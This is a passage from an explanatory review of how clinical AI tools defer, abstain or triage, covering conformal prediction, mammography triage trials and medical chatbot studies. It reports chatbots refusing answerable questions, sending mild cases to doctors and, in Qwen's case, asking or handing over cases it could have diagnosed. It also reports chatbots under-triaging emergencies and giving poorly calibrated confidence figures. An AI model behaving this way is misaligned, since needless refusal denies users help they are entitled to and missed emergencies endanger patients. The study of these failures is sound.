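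A single reviewer also cannot resolve some errors. Zhu gives the example of a lesion with an ambiguous boundary, where several outlines are plausible. Asking another clinician would only add an opinion, so it may be better to record the disagreement or ask a panel to settle it.

The overlap between the tool's mistakes and the clinician's matters too, especially if the tool clears patients whom nobody else will examine. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this arrangement for mammography. A woman is recalled only if both the software and the radiologist find her scan suspicious. If each would miss 10% of cancers, the combination misses 10% when they miss the same cancers and 19% when their misses are unrelated. Unrelated errors reduce false alarms, however. If each would wrongly flag 10% of healthy women, the combination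 flags 10% when they pick the same women and only 1% when their errors are unrelated.

The best software for clearing scans therefore misses the same cancers as the radiologist but raises different false alarms. Mastrianni and colleagues show that the best software for recalling women without asking a radiologist misses different cancers but raises the same false alarms. Their projections for real mammograms reuse scores that radiologists had already given, which assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did before.

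### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. A simple version works like this for three mutually exclusive diagnoses:

1. The developer sets aside 99 patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the tool did not see in training.
2. For each, the developer records how badly the tool did: 1 minus the probability it gave to the true diagnosis.
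3. To reach a guarantee of 90%, the developer finds the 90th smallest of these 99 values. Suppose that it is 0.7.
4. For a new patient, the tool lists every diagnosis to which it gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.7, or 30%.

The tool can answer when a patient's three possible diagnoses have probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, because it returns only the first. With probabilities of 55%, 35% and 10%, it returns the first two and can defer the case to a clinician.

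The guarantee follows from the ranks of the patients' values. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, that patient's value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the list includes the true diagnosis. This holds even if the tool is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a poor tool produces longer lists.

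The guarantee requires *exchangeability*, meaning every ordering of the 100 patients was equally likely. A new hospital can break this assumption if it has a different scanner, a different mix of patients or different habits in ordering tests. If a quarter of its patients have values above 0.7, the sets will contain the true diagnosis only 75% of the time, and the tool's output won't show the drop. Recalibrating on local patients restores the guarantee until the population changes again. Researchers have also developed versions that adjust to drift, though Doku warns that adjusting a threshold doesn't make a confidence signal informative if the signal never tracked the real source of error.

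The 90% is also easy to misread, because it is an average over all patients. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients each receive two diagnoses, always including the true one, and the other 500 each receive a single diagnosis that is right 80% of the time. The sets include the true diagnosis for 900 of the 1,000 patients, which meets the 90% guarantee. But a hospital that acted automatically on every single-diagnosis answer would be wrong for one in five of those patients.

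### A grey zone set by predictive value

A hospital may prefer to state directly how reliable the tool's automatic decisions must be. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SA-ROC, a framework that starts from two such targets. One is the lowest acceptable positive predictive value among patients the tool flags. The other is the lowest acceptable *negative predictive value*, the share of cleared patients who don't have the condition. SA-ROC tries every cut-off on local data to find the highest one below which clearing patients meets the negative target, and the lowest one above which flagging them meets the positive target. Patients who score between the two cut-offs fall into a grey zone for human review.

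Kim and colleagues applied this to two commercial breast cancer algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared, using 1,000 mammograms, 400 of them with cancer. The first algorithm had an AUROC of 0.928 and the second 0.882. At targets below 95%, the first left fewer cases for review than the second. But when the hospital allowed no missed cancers among cleared women, the first could clear only 167 cases, while the second could clear 290.

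The reversal is possible because AUROC averages over all pairs of patients, while the strictest target depends on the single cancer with the lowest score. If an otherwise excellent algorithm gives one cancer a very low score, the cut-off has to be lowered to catch it, and many healthy women are sent to review. At that standard, neither algorithm cleared a woman with cancer in this sample. They differed in how much work they could take off radiologists, although Kim and colleagues call the first algorithm operationally less safe.

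A cancer could still score below the cut-off, even though none in the sample did. With 400 cancers, the data are compatible with up to about 0.7% of all cancers scoring lower than any in the test. Kim and colleagues warn that cut-offs at the strictest levels rest on few cases and may be unstable.

The 40% cancer rate in the sample is a larger obstacle, because predictive values depend on prevalence. One example policy, meant for high-volume screening, requires a negative predictive value of at least 99%. That target is strict when 40% of women have cancer, but in ordinary screening, where fewer than 1% do, a tool could meet it by clearing every woman. Kim and colleagues simulated lower rates, but a hospital would need its own data to set the targets.

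The targets also apply to a whole zone, unlike Chow's limits, which apply to each patient. A group of cleared patients can be 99% healthy on average even if those just under the cut-off have a risk of several per cent. SA-ROC can instead search for the cut-offs with the lowest total penalty, once someone has assigned a penalty to each outcome, including a review. When Kim and colleagues gave missed cancers an extreme penalty, the best policy cleared nobody, as expected from Chow's rule.

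### One reader or two: the MASAI trial

MASAI tested a more cautious arrangement on real patients, in which every mammogram still had at least one human reader. The interim analysis by Lång and colleagues shows how sharply the scores separated women in the software group:

| Score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
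| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |
| No score | 306 | Two | 0 | None found |

When the software failed to produce a score, the woman received the standard two readings, so a technical failure led to more human review.

The table also shows that full automation, clearing everyone with a score of 1 to 7, would have saved 30,464 readings and missed at least six cancers. At 50 readings an hour, the rate Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours on these readings for each cancer found. A screening programme could reasonably decide for or against automation. But a reader sometimes has information that the image lacks. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls followed symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump.

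*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the full trial of almost 106,000 women. Screening found 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. Extra detection does not always benefit patients, since some early cancers would never have caused harm. The software group had 68 cancers that had not yet spread beyond where they began, compared with 45 in the control group. About half of that increase was in high-grade disease, which is more likely to become dangerous.

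The main test was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it in the final results, published in January 2026. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial had set in advance a limit of 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval, 18% more, is just inside it. The result shows that halving the readings for most women did no serious harm, but it does not show that this prevented interval cancers. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

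The effect of the triage rule is hard to separate from that of the software's scores and marks, which radiologists in the software group also saw. Lång and colleagues intended the scores to influence radiologists, expecting fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and fewer missed cancers on high-risk ones. All 16 radiologists worked at one centre, and most were experienced. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless started to use the method, according to Lund University.

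Those regions will have to watch for software updates. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography model that also scores scans up to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%, with no real change for interval cancers. A rule requiring two readers for a score of 10 can therefore select different women after an update.

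### What clinicians do when a tool abstains

Most estimates of the benefits of deferral assume that clinicians decide a deferred case as they would have without the tool. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The participants were mostly physicians, with some physician assistants and nurse practitioners, and nearly all practised hospital medicine.

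In an online survey, each clinician judged nine cases drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as causes, then chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none. The clinicians had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw every prediction of a real model, while 134 saw only some predictions and the message "the model defers to you" in place of the others. The deferral group first had to answer a question correctly to show that they understood this message to be neutral.

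The deferral mechanism was idealised. Jabbour and colleagues already knew the right diagnoses and picked out 28 of the model's 135 predictions, on which its average accuracy was 10%. Hiding these meant hiding mostly wrong answers, which no real confidence score could do so well. The other 107 predictions, with an average accuracy of 91%, always stayed visible. The main results concern only the 28 diagnoses that the model got mostly wrong, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

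| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% (56–75) | 56% (46–66) | 64% (54–73) |
| Missed diagnoses, among conditions present | 39% (30–48) | 44% (35–54) | 46% (37–56) |
| False diagnoses, among conditions absent | 27% (14–45) | 43% (25–62) | 21% (10–37) |
| Treatment accuracy | 64% (54–73) | 53% (42–63) | 58% (47–67) |

Seeing wrong predictions lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 10 points, an instance of automation bias, and withholding those predictions recovered most of the loss. But clinicians who received the deferral message made fewer false diagnoses and missed more real ones than with no AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, a relative increase of 18%, and missed treatments rose by 35%. The intervals are wide, and the rise in missed diagnoses could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was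 statistically significant.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest several explanations. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though the study had tested their understanding. The predictions still on screen may have drawn attention to those conditions and away from the hidden one. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, which may have changed how they reasoned. An earlier study, in which people looked for animals in camera-trap photographs, found that deferral reduced the damage from wrong predictions. In that study, however, the model showed either its whole answer or nothing.

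Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose that 50 of 100 such diagnoses are truly present, and that a miss counts as 20 points of harm and a false alarm as 1. The errors then total about 404 points with no AI, 462 with the wrong predictions shown and 471 with them withheld. With these weights, withholding the wrong predictions would not have helped, although it raised accuracy from 56% to 64%. If misses and false alarms counted equally, withholding would be clearly better than showing.

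The tool still helped on the 107 predictions that were mostly right, where clinicians' accuracy rose from 80% without AI to 85% or 86% with it. Across all 135 predictions, accuracy was about 4 points higher than without AI when the tool deferred, and about 2 points higher when it showed every prediction. A real deferral mechanism would hide some good predictions and show some bad ones, so its benefit would probably be smaller.

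The study was a survey about written cases, and clinicians might behave differently with real patients or after more training with the tool. Still, it gives a concrete reason to distrust simulations of deferral, which reuse decisions clinicians made without AI wherever the tool would have abstained. In this study, a simulation would have predicted that clinicians would miss 39% of the conditions present and have a treatment accuracy of 64%. Clinicians who saw the deferral message actually missed 46%, and their treatment accuracy was 58%. The same problem affects the two thresholds in Chow's rule, which must be calculated from the reviewer's error rate after a deferral. A hospital can measure that rate only by showing clinicians the actual message and counting missed cases and false alarms separately.

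## How do medical chatbots come to refuse, ask for more or send a user to a doctor?

Whether a medical chatbot answers, declines, asks a question or tells the user to go to hospital depends on the language model's training, the written instructions it receives and any separate software that checks the conversation. It usually has no threshold like the one a hospital can lower to get more alerts from a sepsis score. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI figures in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026). Usually no clinician sees the answer before the user does.

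### Training, instructions and filters

During training, developers reward some outputs and penalise others, and the size of the rewards affects how readily a model commits itself. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, give exact figures for a small language model that follows conversations between patients and medical staff, such as an ambulance crew. After every two utterances, it either names a diagnosis or defers. In the part of the reward that concerns accuracy, a correct first diagnosis earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 4.5, and never naming one costs 1.5. If the model is right with probability q, naming a diagnosis is better than never doing so when

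q − 4.5 × (1 − q) > −1.5

This holds when q is above about 55%. If the penalty for a wrong diagnosis were 10 points, q would have to exceed 77%. The developers have in effect chosen a threshold, as in Chow's rule, but nobody can find it by inspecting the finished model. Further rewards for speed and consistency shift the threshold, and changing it requires retraining the model. Developers of general-purpose chatbots mostly reward replies that people or other models rate higher, so they may never state the trade-off.

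Written instructions are easier to change. A company can tell the model to recommend emergency care for certain symptoms, much as Penda's staff adjusted AI Consult's red alerts by rewording its instructions. Companies can also run separate classifiers, programs that read a user's message or the model's reply and then block it or add a warning. A classifier does score text against a threshold, but outsiders rarely know where the company has set it.

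### Stated confidence

A chatbot asked how sure it is will give a percentage, but these percentages are often not calibrated, so an ordinary threshold applied to them may be unreliable. Tang and Chen (2026) explain in *OmniMed-Jev* that a language model calculates the probability of the next fragment of text, not the probability that a diagnosis is correct. They also cite evidence that the later stages of training make models more accurate but inflate their confidence. Testoni and Calixto (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that the reliability of models' uncertainty estimates varies by medical specialty and question type, so a cut-off that works in one specialty may fail in another.

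A chatbot's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Researchers who tested the urgency advice of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, asked it for a confidence figure with each answer. The figures averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of about 8 points in each group, according to the researchers' replies to the journal's reviewers in the *Peer Review File*. If the figures followed a bell curve, withholding every answer with confidence below 78% would remove about 59% of the wrong answers and 44% of the right ones. After adjusting for case difficulty, the researchers could detect no relationship between confidence and accuracy.

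Tang and Chen trained a medical image model to assign a probability to each option on a fixed list. Compared with a version that wrote its answer as text, this reduced calibration error by up to a factor of ten, with similar accuracy on most tasks. A developer could set a threshold on these probabilities, but patients' questions rarely come with a list of possible answers.

### Two opposite failures

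A chatbot can reassure a user who needs urgent help. Advising less urgent care than a patient needs is called *under-triage*, and it can delay treatment until a condition is much harder to reverse. A chatbot can also refuse a question it could have answered safely, or send someone with a mild cold to a doctor. The person with the cold may lose a day's pay and spend money on a needless visit, and other patients wait longer.

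Refusing to answer can be unsafe. A person with chest pain who reads only that the chatbot cannot give medical advice doesn't learn that they may need an ambulance. And if every reply ends with advice to see a doctor, users can't tell when the advice is urgent. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would get a perfect score on a test that counts only missed emergencies, so a fair test has to include people who can stay at home.

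### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that also included findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They tested each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variations, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to care such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 responses.

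The prompt told the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency, to rely only on the information given and to choose even if it would normally ask a question. Three physicians set the correct level using published guidelines. For half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The other half had a single correct answer, with these results in Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement:

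| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The chatbot did worst with the least and most urgent cases. Its errors with patients who could stay at home were mostly mild, usually advice to book an appointment, and it sent none of them to the emergency department. Test results made these errors much less common. When a patient with a sore throat reported a negative strep test and a normal white cell count, the chatbot recommended staying at home all 16 times. Without those results, which most people asking from home don't have, it recommended a doctor 13 times out of 16.

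The 52% figure for emergencies represents 33 errors in 64 responses to only four vignettes, two describing an asthma attack and two describing diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In some of its explanations, the chatbot mentioned a raised carbon dioxide level, an early sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. It made no errors in 128 further responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. Pooling all six emergencies would lower the under-triage rate to 17%, but Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the extra cases more than two weeks later, possibly on a different version of the model.

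Remarks from family or friends had a strong effect only in borderline cases, where two levels were acceptable. In those cases, they raised the share of responses that departed from the chatbot's usual advice from 3.3% to 13.3% (odds ratio 11.7). Of the 32 changed answers, 30 were still medically acceptable. Race and gender had no significant effect, but the data were too sparse to rule out a meaningful one. The under-triage rate for Black patients could have been anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than the rate for white patients.

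Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline and appears as a separate alert below the model's reply. OpenAI designed it for high-risk situations, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). In 224 responses to 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four of the vignettes. It appeared in 23 of 32 responses to a patient who had no method in mind. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared all 16 times when he gave only his symptoms, but never when he added normal laboratory results. Those results have no bearing on his risk, so the banner is not a dependable safeguard. The model's reply could still address the danger when the banner was missing, and it always advised this man to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

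According to the medical magazine Pulse, OpenAI welcomed independent research and said it continuously updates the model, but objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The company also says the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that people will use it to judge urgency despite the disclaimer. That seems right, especially as OpenAI presented the product as a way to learn how urgently to see a clinician. But the objection about typical use is worth testing, and another group has done so.

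### How the format changes the result

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the basic version of each vignette, without the 16 variations. They changed the wording of the message, the form of the answer or both, and kept the medical facts the same:

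| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with all the original restrictions | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| As a patient might write | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| As a patient might write | One letter only | 84.4% | 21% |

The exact prompt produced far less under-triage than the 52% in the first study, but free text produced nearly that much because of how the answers were graded. When the patient with diabetes gave only symptoms, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, seeing someone that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Two language models then graded each answer on the four-level scale, with instructions to score the main recommendation and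 ignore "if" clauses like these. The scale has no level for "today", so they graded this advice as "within 24–48 hours". All the answers that counted as under-triage received that grade.

Across all the vignettes, 60% of free-text answers made more urgent care conditional on something the user should check or report, and 37% asked the user a question. Neither kind of answer fits a test that ends after one message. But a condition also gives the patient a task, and someone who is confused or alone may not manage to measure their ketones. The advice is safe only if it covers that possibility too, as these answers did.

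Requiring a single-letter answer can also make models look worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran a separate experiment with an asthma case they had prepared themselves. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to give a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in none of the 25 letter attempts and all 25 free-text attempts, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats. The researchers had argued in an earlier version of the paper that natural conversation corrects the models' triage. They withdrew that as a general claim in the latest version because the larger experiment showed a slight difference in the opposite direction.

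Written instructions also affected the models' advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and to consider separately how serious a condition was and how soon the patient needed to be seen. With these instructions, GPT-5.3 Instant gave acceptable free-text advice on 90% of the vignettes, up from 74%. That result comes from a single run, but it suggests that a company can considerably change how cautious a chatbot is without retraining it.

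The reply shows that 52% is not a general rate at which chatbots miss emergencies, or even a stable rate for these four vignettes. It does not rule out a problem with ChatGPT Health, which the team could not test because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. In the original study's data, ChatGPT Health scored 80.0% on the basic version of the 60 vignettes, close to the other models, with one error in the four emergencies. The reply also does not affect the findings about the crisis banner. Nor can a change of format resolve a medical disagreement about the asthma patient. The clinician who reviewed answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that this patient had to go to the emergency department, while Ramaswamy and colleagues, citing guidelines, regard the signs as impending respiratory failure. Neither team let the chatbot ask its question, receive an answer and revise its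 advice, which is how people would normally use it.

Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to three chatbots in July 2026. The chatbots answered in their own words, and physicians graded the answers. Of the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the other studies, which used different questions, but they show that chatbots also under-triage when they don't have to choose a lettered answer. When the researchers repeated the questions some days later, between 6% and 15% of the answers differed in a clinically relevant way, depending on the chatbot.

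### Do models abstain when they should?

Medical exams for language models usually reward answering every question, so a model loses nothing by guessing. Some researchers have therefore altered the questions so that abstaining is the right choice. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, MedQAbstain, which removes the correct answer from multiple-choice questions and adds the option "I abstain", presented as a safety-critical decision. The models tested almost always picked a wrong answer instead.

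Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, compared four versions of each MedAbstain question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one without details essential to the answer, and one with both changes. They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, counting how many options a model needed for a 90% guarantee of including the right one. Adding the option to abstain generally increased uncertainty much more than leaving out the essential details. Larger models and step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement.

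This is the reverse of what a safeguard should do, because a missing fact should make a model less sure whether or not it has the option to abstain. Part of the effect may be mechanical, since the model spreads its probability over one more option. Even so, a developer who wants a chatbot to abstain should apparently tell it explicitly that it may.

### Asking for a fact and handing over the case

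A medical chatbot may abstain either because it lacks a fact that the user could supply, such as a temperature or the name of a medicine, or because the patient needs something that no further message can provide, such as an examination, a blood test or a prescription.

The example costs from the previous section (20 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a clinician's review) can be used to decide whether a question is worth asking. A patient with a 10% risk should go to the clinician, at a cost of 0.5. But suppose one question would divide such patients into two equal groups, with risks of 1% and 19%. The chatbot could then clear the first group at an expected cost of 0.2 and send only the second to the clinician, for an average cost of 0.35. The question is worth asking if it costs less than 0.15 in time and effort. If the answer could only move the risk to 8% or 12%, every patient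 would still need the clinician, and the question would only cause delay. In a possible emergency, even a useful question can take too long, so the chatbot should first tell the user to get help.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether models can tell these situations apart. They made 200 cases from 50 synthetic patients by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each record. In each case, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra had to name a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or hand the patient to a clinician, without being told how much of the record was hidden.

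In 137 of the 200 cases, at least two models chose different actions. Gemini named a diagnosis for 92% of patients when given three quarters of the record. Qwen requested more information in 80% of cases when given a quarter of the record, which seems sensible, but still did so in 50% of cases when given the full record.

Qwen's questions were also not clearly better than random ones. Yang and Wu compared the fact Qwen requested with one drawn at random from the same record. Qwen named a diagnosis in 68% of cases after receiving the fact it requested and in 57% after a random one, but its diagnoses were correct about equally often (65% and 67%). The requested fact seems to have made Qwen more likely to answer, but not more accurate when it did.

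Finally, Yang and Wu compared these three choices with a simpler rule under which Qwen could only diagnose or abstain. Their figures imply these totals for the 200 cases:

| Qwen's choices | Correct diagnoses | Wrong diagnoses | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose or abstain | 105 | 32 | 63 |
| Diagnose, ask once or hand over | 78 | 30 | 92 |

With the extra choices, Qwen made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones. This is consistent with excessive caution, although some of the patients left without a diagnosis may have needed a clinician, and the data do not include the right action for each case. The records were synthetic, and Yang and Wu made this comparison only for Qwen, so other models might use the extra choices better.

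### A more recent model

Ge and colleagues included GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and Claude Opus 5, released that July, in their test of when to commit to a diagnosis. Both models followed written instructions, with extended reasoning switched off. In 60 transcripts of simulated ambulance calls, the first diagnosis was right 75% of the time for GPT-6 Sol, 83% for Claude Opus 5 and 68% for a clinician with emergency medical training who read the same transcripts. By the end of the call, GPT-6 Sol was right 81% of the time, Claude Opus 5 80% and the clinician 90%. The models could therefore be useful early in a call, but the clinician made better use of the full conversation.

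Ge and colleagues also measured whether the models deferred when the diagnosis they would otherwise have given was wrong. GPT-6 Sol made the right choice 76% of the time on the ambulance calls but only 57% on 69 interviews from medical examinations, where guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 78% and 56%. The small model that Ge and colleagues had trained to defer did slightly better, at 79% and 62%. So even recent models do not reliably defer when they should, and training them to do so has helped only modestly.

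### Withholding advice until a physician approves it

A developer can avoid relying on the model's judgement by forbidding all individual advice. Google researchers tested this approach with guardrailed AMIE in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025). The chatbot interviews the patient about symptoms and history, and a separate component checks its messages for individual medical advice before the patient sees them. The system then writes a summary, a list of possible diagnoses, a proposed plan and a draft message to the patient. A primary care physician can edit all of these, and the patient receives the advice only after the physician approves it.

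In 60 simulated consultations, the system gathered information and proposed diagnoses and plans better than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians who worked under the same ban on giving advice. Clinicians don't normally work that way, so the comparison probably understates their ability.

In effect, this design defers every case to a physician, however confident the model is. It removes the risk that a patient acts on unchecked advice, but it makes every patient wait. The wait may matter little for a rash but could be dangerous in an asthma attack, so the service also needs a rule that sends emergencies to hospital immediately, and someone has to test how many emergencies that rule misses.

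## How much do error rates differ between patient groups?

A tool's overall error rate can be the same whether its errors are spread evenly across patients or fall mostly on one group. A *patient group* here means patients who share a demographic trait, such as age, sex, race or language, or a clinical one, such as an implanted device. Researchers therefore calculate sensitivity, specificity or AUROC separately for each group. Some have found no detectable gaps, while others have found differences in sensitivity of 10 to 25 percentage points or more. The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure, how researchers define the groups and how many sick patients each group contains.

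### A score for emergency admissions

Some of the clearest recent figures concern a model that predicts whether doctors will admit an emergency patient to hospital. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, built it from 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. It uses information available at triage, such as age, vital signs, the main complaint and whether the patient came by ambulance. They trained one version without the patient's race and another with it, and tested both on 112,864 visits:

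| Patient group | Share admitted | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race | Specificity without race | Specificity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.5% | 65% | 65% | 83% | 82% |
| Asian | 31.1% | 58% | 54% | 90% | 91% |
| Other | 30.2% | 58% | 55% | 90% | 92% |
| Black | 28.4% | 54% | 43% | 89% | 93% |
| Hispanic | 25.1% | 49% | 39% | 90% | 94% |

Without race as an input, the model failed to predict admission for 35% of the White patients whom doctors admitted and 51% of the Hispanic patients they admitted. Adding race widened that gap from 16 percentage points to 26.

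Overall accuracy was about 77% in both versions, so a hospital that checked only accuracy would have seen no change. Among Black patients, adding race produced about 735 more missed admissions and about 774 fewer false alarms, which nearly cancel out in the accuracy figure because it counts both kinds of error equally. The predicted probability of admission fell by an average of only 3 percentage points for Black patients and 5 for Hispanic patients, but that was enough to push many of them below the threshold.

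Chance cannot explain gaps of this size. The test data included 2,360 visits in which doctors admitted a Hispanic patient, enough to estimate that group's sensitivity to within about two percentage points. What the gaps mean for patients' health is less clear, because the model was trained to predict what doctors did. If doctors wrongly sent some Black patients home, a prediction that they would be sent home is counted as correct. If doctors admitted some White patients needlessly, those admissions are counted as cases the model should identify. The table therefore shows how well the model reproduces past admissions in each group, which may differ from how well it detects serious illness.

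### Scores for diabetes in pregnancy and for pancreatic cancer

Other researchers compare groups by AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of machine learning models for early prediction of gestational diabetes*, used records of 27,561 pregnancies at a Dublin hospital to predict which women would develop diabetes during pregnancy. They built several models, some for all women and some only for first or later pregnancies, and averaged the AUROCs for each ethnic group:

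| Patient group | Pregnancies | Share with gestational diabetes | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 24,180 | 10.0% | 0.84 |
| Southeast Asian | 1,360 | 33.9% | 0.76 |
| Other | 824 | 13.7% | 0.90 |
| Black African | 554 | 14.3% | 0.77 |
| Asian | 489 | 21.7% | 0.76 |
| Middle Eastern | 154 | 13.6% | 0.83 |

The models rank the wrong woman higher in about 16% of pairs of Caucasian women and 24% of pairs of Asian women.

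The differences for Black African, Asian and Southeast Asian women were all statistically significant (P < .001), but the test treated each model's AUROC as a separate measurement even though all the models used data from the same hospital's patients. The result is good evidence that the models share a weakness, but weaker evidence that another sample of women would show the same gap. The Southeast Asian figure is the most reliable of the three because it is based on about 460 women with the condition, compared with about 80 for the Black African figure.

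A lower AUROC for one group also does not mean that a tool would miss more women in that group. The models use ethnicity as an input, and a third of the Southeast Asian women developed diabetes, so many of them probably received high scores. A single threshold might well catch a larger share of their cases than of Caucasian women's, while also producing more false alarms. A hospital can find out who would be missed only by choosing a threshold and counting the missed cases in each group.

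The group with the worst results also varies by location. Germaine and colleagues note that models developed in California did well for Hispanic women and tended to do worse for Caucasian women.

When a condition is rare, even a very large study may contain too few cases for a stable comparison between patient groups. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model*, tested a model on 350,677 members of a Californian health system aged 50 to 84, of whom 253 developed the main form of pancreatic cancer within 18 months. Most records lacked at least one measurement the model needed, so the researchers compared three ways of handling missing data. One method used a separate model for each pattern of missing data. With it, flagging the riskiest 1% of patients caught 9 of 36 cancers in Black patients (25%) and 28 of 115 in White patients (24%). Another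 method estimated the missing values in a fixed order, and flagging the riskiest 1% then caught 6 of 36 (17%) and 25 of 115 (22%). Catching two more cancers in Black patients would have closed that gap.

Chen and colleagues flagged the riskiest 1% within each group, for example 330 of 32,951 Black patients, so each group effectively had its own threshold. A single threshold for everyone would probably catch fewer of the Black patients' cancers, because the model was least well calibrated for them and tended to underestimate their risk. They warn that this underestimation could make doctors less likely to investigate Black patients further.

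### Studies that found no significant difference

*Development and validation of an interpretable longitudinal preeclampsia risk prediction* (Eberhard, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy whose main sign is high blood pressure. The data covered 101,357 deliveries at three hospitals in New England, 6,160 of them with preeclampsia. The share of cases the model caught did not differ significantly among White, Black, Hispanic and Asian women, or between women with public and private insurance. The researchers tested significance by resampling the data 1,000 times to estimate how easily chance could produce each difference.

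This null result is fairly informative because the data contained many cases. One version of the model, which predicts at 14 weeks, flagged 31% of the women in the test data, including 68% of those who later developed preeclampsia. The test data probably included about 200 cases in Black women and 600 in White women. With those numbers, a gap of 11 percentage points, like the one between White and Black patients in the first version of the emergency model, would have been statistically significant about four times in five. A gap of 5 points would usually not have reached significance.

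However, this result covers only missed cases. Preeclampsia developed in 11% of the Black women and 5% of the White women, so the model could catch the same share of cases in both groups and still raise false alarms at different rates. The finding also may not hold elsewhere. The models' AUROCs fell from 0.71–0.80 to 0.57–0.70 among women from eight other US sites.

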